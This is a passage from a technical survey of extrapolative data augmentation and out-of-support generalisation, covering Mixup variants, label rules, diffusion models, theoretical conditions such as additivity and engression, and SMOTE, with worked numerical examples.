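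### Combining many examples

With two examples, extrapolation can only reach points on the line through them. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization*, a 2022 paper, extends it to *k* latent vectors. It starts with positive weights $a_i$ that add up to 1 and changes them to

$$\tilde{a}_i=\lambda a_i-\frac{\lambda-1}{k}$$

The new weights still add up to 1, but some may be negative. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.87, 0.27 and −0.13 at λ = 2. Using the new weights in the weighted sum gives a point in the same direction from the average of the *k* vectors as the original mixture, but λ times as far away. Training also adjusts λ, so the distance doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

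Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BrokenBind*, use combinations of many vectors to fill in a missing type of data. Suppose one dataset pairs sound with video and another pairs video with text, and the aim is to match sounds to texts. No dataset contains both. BrokenBind uses video, which the datasets share, to invent text embeddings for the first dataset:

1. Write each video embedding from the first dataset as a weighted sum of the video embeddings from the second.
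2. Apply the same weights to the text embeddings that belong to those videos.
3. Train the encoders to match the resulting pseudo-embedding with the real sound and video.

Huang and colleagues introduce the method as an extension of Mixup from interpolation to extrapolation. With two examples, the weights are λ and 1 − λ, which add up to 1, so the result is an affine combination. But BrokenBind's combinations are linear and generally not affine, because it computes the weights with a pseudo-inverse (a generalisation of dividing by a matrix), which doesn't require them to add up to 1. For example, if the second dataset has video embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), a new embedding (0.6, 0.8) gets the weights 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4.

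If the rows of $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the video embeddings of the two datasets and those of $T_2$ the text embeddings of the second, the pseudo-embeddings are

$$\tilde{T}_1=V_1V_2^{+}T_2$$

where $V_2^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. The product $V_2^{+}T_2$ contains exactly the coefficients of a least-squares regression of text on video. So BrokenBind in effect fits a linear model on the second dataset and uses its predictions in the first. These will be good if the relation between video and text is nearly linear and the same in both datasets. The method also computes the embeddings in a second way and penalises differences between the two versions.

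BrokenBind started from ImageBind, a pretrained model that maps several types of data into one space, and raised its score for finding texts that match a sound from 11.4 to 35.3 out of 100. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 12.4. Removing the pseudo-embeddings reduced performance more than removing any other part tested. However, ImageBind had already learned from both sound and text, so the type of data missing from the dataset was not new to the model.

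### Three ways to label a new example

Where to put an example and how to label it are separate choices. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), for instance, uses one weight to mix the inputs and another to mix the labels. Examples placed beyond the data have no observed label to compare against, and researchers have chosen their labels in three ways: keeping the class label, extending the labels linearly, or using another model to assign one.

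#### Keeping the class label

This rule assumes that the step stays within the class. It is a special case of the linear rule, because $1.5y-0.5y=y$ when both examples have the same label *y*. The labels in GE3 also combine to $y_s-y_s+y_t=y_t$.

The two rules differ once the examples belong to different classes. Move an image of a cat away from an image of a dog with *t* = 0.5, and its linear label is 150% cat and −50% dog. Cross-entropy then becomes

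$$-1.5\ln p_{\text{cat}}+0.5\ln p_{\text{dog}}$$

which falls without limit as $p_{\text{dog}}$ approaches zero. Training would push the network towards infinite confidence. The linear rule therefore works better for quantities than for classes, unless one changes the loss.

#### Extending the label linearly

Zhang and colleagues ended their Mixup paper by asking whether extrapolating inputs and labels together could make models robust far from the training data, an idea they called speculative. When the label is a quantity, one can calculate how wrong the extrapolated labels would be.

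Let *f* be the true relation between a single input and the label. The new input is $x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2$, and the linear rule gives it the label $\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$. That label lies on the straight line through the two examples. The standard theorem on interpolation errors, given in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lagrange interpolation formula*, then yields

$$\text{label}-f(x)=\tfrac12\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,f''(\xi)\,(x_1-x_2)^2$$

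for a function that is twice differentiable. The second derivative $f''$ measures how sharply the relation curves, and ξ is some point between the smallest and the largest of $x_1$, $x_2$ and *x*. The formula holds both inside and outside the segment between the examples. Outside, one of the two weights is negative, so the error changes sign if the curvature keeps its own.

Take $f(x)=x^3$ and the examples (2, 8) and (4, 64):

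| New input | Weight on the example at 2 | Linear label | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 36 | 27 | +9 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 92 | 125 | −33 |
| 6 | −1 | 120 | 216 | −96 |
| 8 | −2 | 176 | 512 | −336 |

Here $f''(\xi)=6\xi$. At the midpoint the formula gives an error of 3ξ, which equals 9 for ξ = 3. At 5 it gives −9ξ, which equals −33 for ξ ≈ 3.67.

Inside the segment, λ(1 − λ) is at most 1/4, and ξ lies between two observed inputs. Outside the segment, the magnitude of λ(1 − λ) grows without limit as the new point moves further away, and ξ can lie where there are no observations. Bounding the error there requires an assumption about how much the relation curves beyond the data.

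The usual way to avoid bad labels when interpolating is to mix examples that are closer together. *RegMix* (2021) limits the distance between the inputs it mixes. *C-Mixup* (2022) makes pairs with similar labels more likely, which is less reliable when different inputs can have the same label. For $y=x^2$, the inputs −3 and 3 both have the label 9, so linear interpolation also gives their midpoint the label 9, although the true value there is 0.

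Closer partners help much less outside the segment. Let *g* be the gap between the two examples and *h* the distance from the nearer one to the new input. The size of the error is then

$$\tfrac12\,|f''(\xi)|\,h\,(h+g)$$

As *g* shrinks to zero, this approaches $\tfrac12|f''(\xi)|h^2$, not zero. In the cubic example, a partner very close to 4 would give the input 5 a label of about 112, still 13 too low. Close partners also magnify noise. With *h* = 1 and *g* = 0.1, an error of 1 in the partner's label changes the new label by 10. DeVries and Taylor's fixed *t* avoids this by shortening the step when the neighbour is closer, but the new examples then stay near the data.

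#### Asking another model

The third way to get labels is to train a model on the observed data and use its predictions as pseudo-labels. *Reliable OOD Virtual Screening with Extrapolatory Pseudo-Label Matching* (Qu, Vaduri and colleagues, 2024) describes EXPLOR, a drug-screening method that moves latent vectors outward from the centre of the data. These new points have no reliable true labels, so EXPLOR labels them with an ensemble of models.

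A pseudo-label doesn't require a partner example, and it is always a valid prediction, so it can't give "dog" a probability of −50%. But the model that supplies it also has to extrapolate. In the cubic example, the correct label for the input 5 is 125. A decision tree, whose predictions are constant beyond the last example, might label it 64. A straight line would give 92, and a parabola that also passes through (0, 0) would give 110. A second model trained on any of these labels learns the first model's assumption about what happens beyond the data, along with its error.

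### Generating examples between and beyond the extremes

A generative model learns to produce new examples instead of combining old ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. A classifier can steer these steps towards a chosen class, a technique called guidance.

In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model only on faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not smiling. When they steered it towards both classes at once, it generated faces with slight smiles. They had used classifiers to remove slight smiles from the training set, but the classifiers may have missed some, so they repeated the experiment with images of a white circle that was always in the left or right fifth of the picture. When they steered this model towards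 both classes, 78% of the generated images had the circle in the middle three-fifths, where no training image had one.

The middle is outside the support, as it was for the rotated digits of Verma and colleagues, but has data on both sides. What lies there can also be ambiguous. Between blond and black hair, the model could produce brown hair or a head that is half blond and half black. Deschenaux and colleagues leave extrapolation past the extremes to future work. They argue that it requires a model that can produce such images and a signal to steer it towards them, and that a classifier trained only on the observed range is unlikely to provide that signal.

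Two years later, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how far such models get. They trained diffusion models on simple shapes and gave them the desired property as a number. These were the shares of correct images:

| Property | Training range | Unseen values inside the range | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
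| Position of a circle | a central square | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Angle of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | – | 52.5% |

The averages don't show where the models failed. Every trained model could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels, but none could draw them at 27 pixels or more. Four of ten training runs were accurate at every angle, while three failed badly near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. An out-of-range value for one property could also cause errors in another. When only the position was out of range, accuracy on size fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%.

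For augmentation, this is again a labelling problem. The natural label for a generated image is the requested value, so if someone requests a radius of 30 pixels and the model draws a smaller circle, the label is wrong. One can measure a simple shape such as a circle and correct the label, but measuring most properties takes another model, which may itself be unreliable outside the training range.

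Combining conditions has a similar problem. Suppose we have images of cells treated with drug A, with drug B and with neither, and want to generate images of cells treated with both. If the drugs affect separate mechanisms, the logarithms of the three probability densities combine with weights of 1, 1 and −1, the same weights used to add the difference between two examples to a third. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) found that this often fails even when the formula is right. The desired images are rare under each of the observed conditions, so the diffusion model's estimates are poor where the formula uses them. Methods that correct the sampling process don't fix those estimates, and they sometimes made the results worse.

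Under stronger assumptions, a model can in theory generate data far from its training data. Aragam, Lyu and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation*, assume a baseline dataset plus further datasets that each shift one latent factor and together cover every factor. They also assume a decoder that never stretches or shrinks distances by more than a fixed ratio. They prove that a model trained on all the datasets can generate data for new combinations of factors and for much larger shifts. The latent factors in their proof follow bell curves, which never reach zero, so even the most distant cases are extremely unlikely under the training distribution but not strictly outside its support.

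## What must be true for a model to be right outside its training support?

Suppose that every training input lies between 0 and 1, and consider two possible worlds. In one, the correct function is $f_1(x)=x$. In the other it is $f_2(x)=x+5\max(0,x-1)$. The two functions are identical on the support, but at *x* = 2 their values are 2 and 7. Data from the two worlds look exactly alike, so training produces the same model $\hat f$ in both. Its prediction at 2 can't be right in both, because at any point

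$$|\hat f(x)-f_1(x)|+|\hat f(x)-f_2(x)|\ge|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|$$

The prediction is therefore wrong by 2.5 or more in at least one of the worlds. Collecting more data closes the gaps between training examples but doesn't help here, because even infinitely many examples would be the same in both worlds.

Augmentation doesn't help by itself either. A method such as Mixup computes artificial examples from the data by a fixed rule, so it produces the same ones in both worlds. They may change the prediction at 2, but they improve it only if the rule suits the world in question. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Exactness at Inference* that many parameter settings of a large network fit the data perfectly, so the data alone can't be used to choose between them.

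A correct prediction outside the support therefore needs an assumption about what happens there. This assumption may be part of the augmentation rule, the network or the training procedure.

### What a standard network assumes

Ordinary networks have a default assumption, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out for networks of ReLU units. Along any straight line leading away from the origin, the predictions soon become linear. For a direction *v* and a distance *t*, they prove that

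$$f(tv+hv)-f(tv)\to\beta_v h\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. The remaining error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*.

The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. This makes training equivalent to a simpler method, kernel regression. Any finite ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so its predictions must become linear far enough from the training data. The theorem also gives the rate at which this happens. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became linear almost immediately outside the data, where straight lines fitted them with an *R*² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

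These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along any ray from the origin.

Expansion with linear labels relies on much the same assumption as a ReLU network, that the function is roughly linear beyond the training data. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on $y=x^2$ between −3 and 3 continues roughly along the line $6x-9$ above 3. At *x* = 6 it therefore predicts about 27 instead of 36. Extending the line through the examples at 0 and 3 gives an artificial label of 18 at *x* = 6, so training on that label would make the prediction worse.

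The network may be wrong outside its training support even when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, it learns a linear target everywhere if the support contains a connected region with points in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. When they restricted some input dimensions to positive values, or held one constant, the networks extrapolated badly. A ReLU network can have different slopes on the two sides of zero, so if it trains on $y=5x$ with positive inputs only, $5x$ and $5\max(0,x)$ fit equally well. Linear regression needs less coverage because it fits the same slope on both sides.

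Expansion could supply the missing negative inputs in this case. Combining the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10) with weights 3 and −2 gives (−1, −5), which is correct because the target is linear. Mixup would produce only positive inputs. Neither method reveals the effect of an input that is constant in the data.

Wu and colleagues extended the linear result to ReLU networks of any depth, and showed that networks which multiply the outputs of their layers extrapolate as polynomials instead. They also state that such a network learns any quadratic function exactly if the training set contains the unit vectors along each axis, in both directions. This can't be true as printed, because different quadratic functions can have the same values at all of those points. With two inputs, the unit vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and $x_1x_2$ is zero at all four, as is the function that is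 zero everywhere.

Image classifiers may tend towards a constant prediction, rather than becoming linear, as their inputs become more unusual. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and others that found this tendency in networks with high-dimensional inputs. The constant was close to the best single answer for the whole training set.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A weaker assumption than linearity is that several factors contribute separately. If $f(a,b)=g(a)+h(b)$, then

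$$f(a,b)=f(a,b_0)+f(a_0,b)-f(a_0,b_0)$$

for any values $a_0$ and $b_0$. Three observed combinations determine a fourth, however curved *g* and *h* are.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) applies this to images of two balls that move up and down. The training set contained no image with both balls in the upper half. If the background is black, such an image can be made by adding an image in which only the left ball is high to one in which only the right ball is high, then subtracting one in which both are low. The result is exact if each ball's low position is the same across these images.

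The weights are 1, 1 and −1, the same as when adding the difference between two examples to a third, so that rule matches additive structure if the examples differ in the right factors. Pixel Mixup violates additive structure by producing faint balls at several heights at once. Mixing the true heights does better but reaches only half of the missing region, because the other half lies outside the hull of the observed heights.

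Lachapelle and colleagues prove that an autoencoder can find the factors from the images alone if its decoder adds up one image per object. The autoencoder must reconstruct the training images perfectly, and the observed heights must form one connected region. The true decoder must also be additive and sufficiently curved, and each object's image must reveal its position. Under these conditions, the learned decoder is right for every combination of positions that each appeared in training, even if they never appeared together. In the experiment, the score for how well the learned latent values tracked the true heights in images with both balls high was 89.5 out of 100 with the additive decoder and 73.7 with an unrestricted one.

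A model can give each factor its own latent variable and still be wrong on new combinations of factors, because an unrestricted decoder can output anything for them. Additivity also fails when one ball hides part of the other.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow for such overlaps. They assume that each part goes through its own unknown function and that a *known* function combines the results. In their experiments, networks drew two simple shapes from their positions, sizes, shapes and colours. During training, one of the two shapes always kept a standard appearance or nearly so, while the other varied freely. A score of 1 means perfect images, and 0 is as good as always drawing the average image:

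| Network | Combinations like those in training | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole image | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One network per shape, with a known way of overlaying them | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Same, but with some positions missing from training | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The single network could draw all combinations when it had trained on all of them, scoring 0.931, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain its failure. In the last row, the errors occurred exactly at the positions missing from training. The compositional assumption covers only new combinations, not new values of a single factor.

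The training set also has to show enough of each part. When the shapes were always so close together that part of one was never visible, the score over all combinations fell to 0.589. But a version with partly transparent shapes scored 0.979 despite violating a condition of the theorem, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. These networks received the true properties of each shape as input. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for autoencoders that have to find the objects themselves, in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*.

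CutMix also makes new combinations of familiar parts, but its labels are right only if the parts contribute to the label in proportion to their area. In the two-pixel example, it combined a black image (0, 0) and a white one (1, 1) into (1, 0). If the label is the sum of the pixels, the originals have labels 0 and 2, and CutMix correctly gives the new image 1. If the label is the difference in brightness between the pixels, both originals have label 0, so CutMix gives the new image 0 as well, but its true label is 1.

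### Differences that recur

A new input can be unlike every training example and still differ from one of them in a familiar way. *Bilinear transduction*, a method from *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023), uses this by predicting from two things: a training example $x_a$, called the anchor, and the difference between the new input and the anchor. The prediction is a product of learned vectors:

$$\hat f(x)=\varphi(x-x_a)\cdot\psi(x_a)$$

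*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) explains that this turns an input outside the support into a new combination of an anchor and a difference that both occur in training.

Suppose the true function is $2^x$ and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The input 6 is far outside the support, but it equals the anchor 3 plus 3, the difference between the training inputs 0 and 3. The function has the required form because $2^{3+3}=2^3\cdot2^3$, so the prediction is 8 × 8 = 64, which is correct. The input 7 can't be predicted this way because it would need a difference of at least 4, and the largest difference between training inputs is 3.

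How well this works depends on how many products the function needs. An exponential needs one, while a quadratic needs three, since $(x_a+\Delta)^2=x_a^2+2x_a\Delta+\Delta^2$. More products take more observed pairs to determine. With unlimited products, any function would fit, and the observed pairs would no longer determine the unobserved ones.

#### Materials and molecules

In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the search for materials and molecules with exceptional properties. They trained on examples with ordinary values of a property and tested on the 5% with the highest values. For each test material, they chose the anchor whose difference from it was most similar to a difference between two training materials.

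To predict the stiffness of B₄ReU, for example, the method used BiHoPd as the anchor. The difference between these two materials resembles the one between B₄ReTh and BiDyPd, which were both in the training set. B₄ReU has uranium where B₄ReTh has thorium, and BiHoPd has holmium where BiDyPd has dysprosium. Each substitution swaps one heavy metal for another nearby in the periodic table.

The method had the lowest average error on ten of twelve properties of solids and on all four properties of molecules, although several of the margins were smaller than the uncertainty. The researchers also measured precision, the share of truly exceptional candidates among those a model ranked highest, with a correction for how rare such candidates are. These are some of the results. The errors are comparable only within a row, and those for thermal conductivity refer to its base-10 logarithm:

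| Property | Error, best other method | Error, transduction | Precision, best other method | Precision, transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (Materials Project) | 57.8 | 45.8 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Yield strength of steels | 731 | 591 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Thermal conductivity | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Elastic anisotropy | 60.0 | 59.8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Hydration energy of molecules | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
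| Solubility of molecules | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The steel dataset has only 312 entries, so its test set contains about 16 exceptional steels. For molecules, Segal and colleagues report a 1.5-fold improvement in precision, but nearly all of it comes from hydration energy. On the other three properties, transduction did about as well as the best alternative.

These results are weaker evidence of extrapolation than they appear, because the researchers selected the test materials by property value, not composition. A material with a record value may still have a composition well inside the training support.

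The training procedure also gives more weight to high values. The model learns to predict each material only from anchors with a lower value, so in a training set of *n* materials, the one with the highest value is a target *n* − 1 times, one in the middle about *n*/2 times, and the lowest never. This is a form of resampling, which also explained part of the gains from selective Mixup. It may help on a test of high values even if using differences doesn't, and the main comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

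#### Which expansion rule matches

If differences between examples recur, adding the difference between two examples to a third gives the right positions for new inputs. For example, B₄ReU is close to BiHoPd + B₄ReTh − BiDyPd. GE3 relies on the same assumption when it transfers the variation within one class to another.

The labels are harder to get right. Combining them with the same weights as the inputs assumes that a difference has the same effect on every anchor. For $2^x$, the step from 0 to 3 raises the label by 7, so applying that step to the anchor 3 labels the input 6 as 8 + 7 = 15 instead of 64. Taking logarithms of the labels first would make the rule exact, but that requires knowing that the relation is exponential. Keeping the anchor's label would also be wrong, since it assumes that the difference has no effect.

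### Noise that shows what lies ahead

Random variation in the outcomes can contain information about inputs beyond the data, if it enters in the right place. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, assume that nature adds noise to the input *before* applying the function:

$$Y=g(X+\eta)$$

Take $g(x)=x^3$, inputs between 0 and 2, and noise η that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. One can work out *g*(3) from the data as follows:

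1. At each input, the median outcome is *g*(*x*), because *g* is increasing and the median of the noise is zero. This gives *g* from 0 to 2.
2. At *x* = 1, the largest possible outcome is 8. Since *g*(2) = 8, the largest noise value must be 1.
3. At *x* = 2, the largest possible outcome is 27. It comes from the largest noise value, so *g*(3) = 27.

Least squares estimates only the mean outcome, which is 10 at *x* = 2, and discards the information about larger values. Quantile regression fits a separate curve for each percentile, so it retains the spread but doesn't connect the top curve at *x* = 2 with the median curve at *x* = 3. Engression connects them by training a network to reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes with a single function *g* and noise added to its input.

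The argument fails if the noise is added after the function, as in $Y=g(X)+\varepsilon$, because a large outcome at *x* = 2 then provides no information about *g*(3). The spread of outcomes can give some evidence of which case applies, since noise on the input makes outcomes vary more where the function is steep. In the example, they range from 0 to 8 at *x* = 1 and from 1 to 27 at *x* = 2. But the data cannot guarantee that this pattern continues outside the support. Shen and Meinshausen conclude from their tests that noise on the input is a suitable assumption for many real datasets.

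An expansion rule that matches this assumption would take an example at the edge of the data with an unusually high outcome and move its input outward, keeping the label. Moving (2, 27) to (3, 27) places it exactly on the curve. Adding random noise to the input while keeping the label violates the assumption, because it moves examples with high outcomes inward as often as outward. Mixup also does harm here, because averaging (2, 27) with (2, 1) gives (2, 14) and loses the extreme outcome that revealed *g*(3).

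### Very smooth functions

The two worlds at the start differed only beyond *x* = 1, which required a function with a kink. *Holomorphic* functions are too smooth to differ in this way. A function is holomorphic on a region of complex numbers if it equals a power series around every point of the region. Two holomorphic functions that agree on an interval agree on the whole region, so perfect knowledge of such a function on the support would determine it elsewhere in the region.

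Small errors in the data bring the problem back. The degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 but equals 262,087 at *x* = 2. Adding a millionth of it to a function changes the function by at most a millionth on the interval but shifts its value at 2 by 0.26.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, worked out how far one can extrapolate under these conditions. The distance depends on the nearest singularity, a point where the function stops being holomorphic. For 1/(*x* + 3) this is *x* = −3, so with data between −1 and 1 one can hope to reach any interval from −ω to ω with ω < 3. Let $\zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}$. In one dimension, a polynomial of degree *n* can approximate the function on the larger interval with an error of the order

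$$n\left(\frac{\zeta(\omega)}{\zeta(3)}\right)^n$$

but an error made on the support can grow by a factor of the order $n\,\zeta(\omega)^n$. For ω = 2, each extra degree multiplies the approximation error by about 0.64 and the possible growth of other errors by about 3.7. To keep predictions stable, one has to raise the degree slowly, and accuracy then improves much more slowly with more data.

Requiring stability slows learning less for functions of many variables, because they are slow to learn even inside the support. Adcock and colleagues consider functions that depend less and less on each further variable. If the dependence falls fast enough for the size of the test region, the error falls as a power of the number of examples *m*, roughly as $m^{1-1/p}$, where *p* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the dependence falls faster. This holds for any test distribution in the region,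 even one entirely outside the training support. If the region is wider than the support by the same modest amount in every variable, the power can be the same as inside the support.

For a product of 32 functions similar to 1/(*x* + 3), the theory guarantees convergence only for ω below 1.343, but in their experiments the error of a fitted polynomial also fell steadily at ω = 1.6 and 1.8. When ordinary neural networks learned a standard model of an electrical circuit from $m$ examples, the error fell as $m^{-0.4}$ inside the support and as $m^{-0.19}$ at ω = 1.3. Halving the error took about six times as many examples inside the support and 38 times as many at ω = 1.3.

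Expansion with two examples doesn't use this smoothness, because its labels always lie on a straight line. The label-error formula bounds the resulting error if one knows how much the function curves, but more data doesn't remove it. A rule that matches the assumption combines more examples, with weights that make the label exact for polynomials of higher degree. These are still affine combinations. For 1/(*x* + 3), evenly spaced examples from −1 to 1 give these labels at *x* = 2, where the true value is 0.2:

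| Examples | Weights | Label | Possible shift if each observed label is off by up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1, −3, 3 | 0.250 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 5, −24, 45, −40, 15 | 0.221 | 1.29 |

Five examples give the best label when the data are exact, but if the data have errors of 0.01, the label they give may be wrong by more than six times the true value.

### Does the model have to be exact?

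Rocha and colleagues propose a single criterion to replace such lists of assumptions. They argue that even a system that fits its training data closely will generalise outside the training distribution only if the representation it uses for a prediction is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data.

To be right outside its training support, a model must be able to represent the mechanism exactly, and the data must determine which of the representable functions is correct. A ReLU network can represent $|x|$, and it extrapolates the function almost perfectly if the training interval contains zero. It can't represent $x^2$ exactly, so it fails to extrapolate that function. It can represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but training data that covers only three of them provides no information about the rest.

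The main experiment uses the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, with training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points at distances of up to 4. A search through formulas built from a fixed set of operations found the function exactly. The sine repeats whenever $x^2+y^2$ grows by 2π, so 56.3% of the test points had an equivalent value of $x^2+y^2$ within the training range. On these points the formula was right to about 16 decimal places. An ensemble of neural networks had an error of 4.43, although the true values lie between −1 and 1.

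Distance from the data was a misleading guide to which answers the data determined. The 56.3% were on average farther from the nearest training point than the others, at 1.16 compared with 0.82. The formula search also relied on an assumption, though one that a reader can inspect. It succeeded only because its set of operations included the sine, and it found no adequate formula when the researchers removed that operation.

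Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion isn't a theorem and list findings that would refute it. One is that accuracy outside the support keeps improving with more data for a mechanism the model can't represent. Adcock and colleagues seem to have found this. No polynomial equals 1/(*x* + 3), yet the error of fitted polynomials outside the support falls towards zero as data accumulate. Each fitted polynomial is still inexact and fails beyond the singularity, but this supports a much narrower claim, that only an exact model is right at *every* distance.

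The criterion also has difficulty with classification. Suppose the class depends on whether *x* is positive, and a classifier trained on inputs between −1 and 1 places the boundary at 0.01 instead of 0. The classifier is a fitted approximation, but it correctly classifies every input outside the training range.

Useful extrapolation therefore doesn't require exactness. A model can be accurate at a limited distance from its training data if something, such as smoothness, limits how quickly its errors grow, or if small errors don't change the answer. The exactness criterion is more useful as a warning about ordinary regression networks far from their training data.

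The warning also applies to augmentation with a perfect rule. For the sine function above, one could move each training point outward until $x^2+y^2$ has grown by 2π and keep its label. Every artificial example would be correct, but nobody would choose this rule without knowing the formula. A network trained on these examples would still only approximate the function, though over a larger region. With $y=x^2$, correct artificial examples out to *x* = 6 would correct a ReLU network's prediction at that point, but the network would then continue along the line $12x-36$ and predict about 108 instead of 144 at *x* = 12.

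## Do these methods work on any data given as real-valued vectors?

Averaging and scaling work on any list of numbers, whether it describes an image, a patient or a molecule. People averaged rows of tables in this way long before Mixup. Some other methods are specific to one kind of data, such as flipping photographs left to right, or to one formula, such as moving examples outward until a sine wave repeats.

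### SMOTE

In 2002, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues proposed SMOTE for tables in which one class is rare, such as the fraudulent payments in a bank's records. For an example $x$ of the rare class, the method finds the five nearest neighbours in the same class, picks one of them, $x'$, at random, and adds

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+t\,(x'-x),\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

to the training set with the rare label. With a single random $t$, the new example lies on the line between the two. The pseudocode in the paper draws a new $t$ for every column, though, which can put the example anywhere in the box that has $x$ and $x'$ at opposite corners. That version can leave the hull, as CutMix can.

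Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, found that balancing the classes with methods like SMOTE improved weak classifiers but not strong ones, such as boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). They also found that earlier studies had tended to test balancing in settings that favour it.

One such setting is a fixed cut-off. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and a classifier flags a payment when it puts the probability of fraud above 50%. It will flag very few payments. Copying the fraudulent payments until they make up half the data multiplies the predicted odds of fraud by 99, so a payment that would have got 1% now gets 50%. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 1% has the same effect without any artificial data. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk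 prediction models*, similarly found that balancing the data, with SMOTE or by other means, didn't make logistic regression better at ranking patients by risk and made the predicted risks far too high.

A large part of SMOTE's reputation is therefore due to resampling, which also explained nearly all of the gain when Kumar and colleagues added examples of a rare type of voice request.

### What averaging and scaling assume

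Averaging doesn't depend on the units. For any matrix $A$ and vector $b$,

$$A\big(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j\big)+b=\lambda(Ax_i+b)+(1-\lambda)(Ax_j+b)$$

so a mixture of two people's heights describes the same height in centimetres as in inches. SMOTE is more sensitive, because changing the unit of one column can change which examples are neighbours.

Whoever prepares the data can change which value lies halfway between two others by using a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one. For example, the average of incomes of £10,000 and £1,000,000 is £505,000, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives £100,000.

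Scaling also needs a centre. Doubling 20°C gives 40°C, while doubling the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 68°F, gives 136°F, or about 58°C. Doubling the distance from the mean instead gives the same temperature on both scales.

Some columns use numbers to label categories. If a table codes blood groups A, B and O as 1, 2 and 3, averaging A and O gives B. Giving each group its own column avoids this. The mixture is then half A and half O, which no patient has, but a network can at least distinguish it from B.

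Columns can also depend on one another. For example, someone 1.6 metres tall who weighs 51.2 kg has a body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) of 20, and someone 2 metres tall who weighs 120 kg has an index of 30. Averaging the two rows gives a height of 1.8 metres, a weight of 85.6 kg and an index of 25, but a person of that height and weight would have an index of 26.4. Averaging preserves linear relations, such as a total being the sum of its parts, but not nonlinear ones.

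A method can therefore run on any vectors without knowing what they represent, but the person who chose the vectors usually did know.

### Choosing the operations automatically

*MODALS*, which Cheung and Yeung published in 2021, leaves part of that choice to a search. It trains an encoder together with a classifier and applies four operations to the latent vectors. In each case the new vector keeps the label of the original, $z$:

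| Operation | New vector | Where the other vectors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | $z+\lambda(z_h-z)$ | $z_h$ is a hard example of the same class, far from its centre |
| Extrapolation | $z+\lambda(z-\mu)$ | $\mu$ is the mean of the class |
| Noise | $z+\lambda\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ is random, with the spread of the class |
| Difference | $z+\lambda(z_j-z_k)$ | $z_j$ and $z_k$ are two examples of the same class |

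The extrapolation step moves away from the class mean, not from a neighbour as in DeVries and Taylor. A policy sets how often and how strongly to apply each operation. Cheung and Yeung search for a policy by training a population of models in parallel. They periodically replace the parameters and policies of the worst models with those of the best, then make small random changes to the copied policies, so the policy can change during training.

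*MODALS* reports gains on text, tables, time series and images. It uses the same four operations for all of them, but the encoder's design depends on the type of data, so knowledge about that type is built into the encoder instead of the operations. The search also favours policies that help on the validation examples. When these come from the same distribution as the training data, the search doesn't favour policies that help outside the support of that distribution.

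### Mixing without labels

Mixing has another use when most examples are unlabelled. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same example, and to keep the vectors of different examples apart. Photographs are usually altered by cropping them or changing their colours, but there is no obvious equivalent for a row of measurements.

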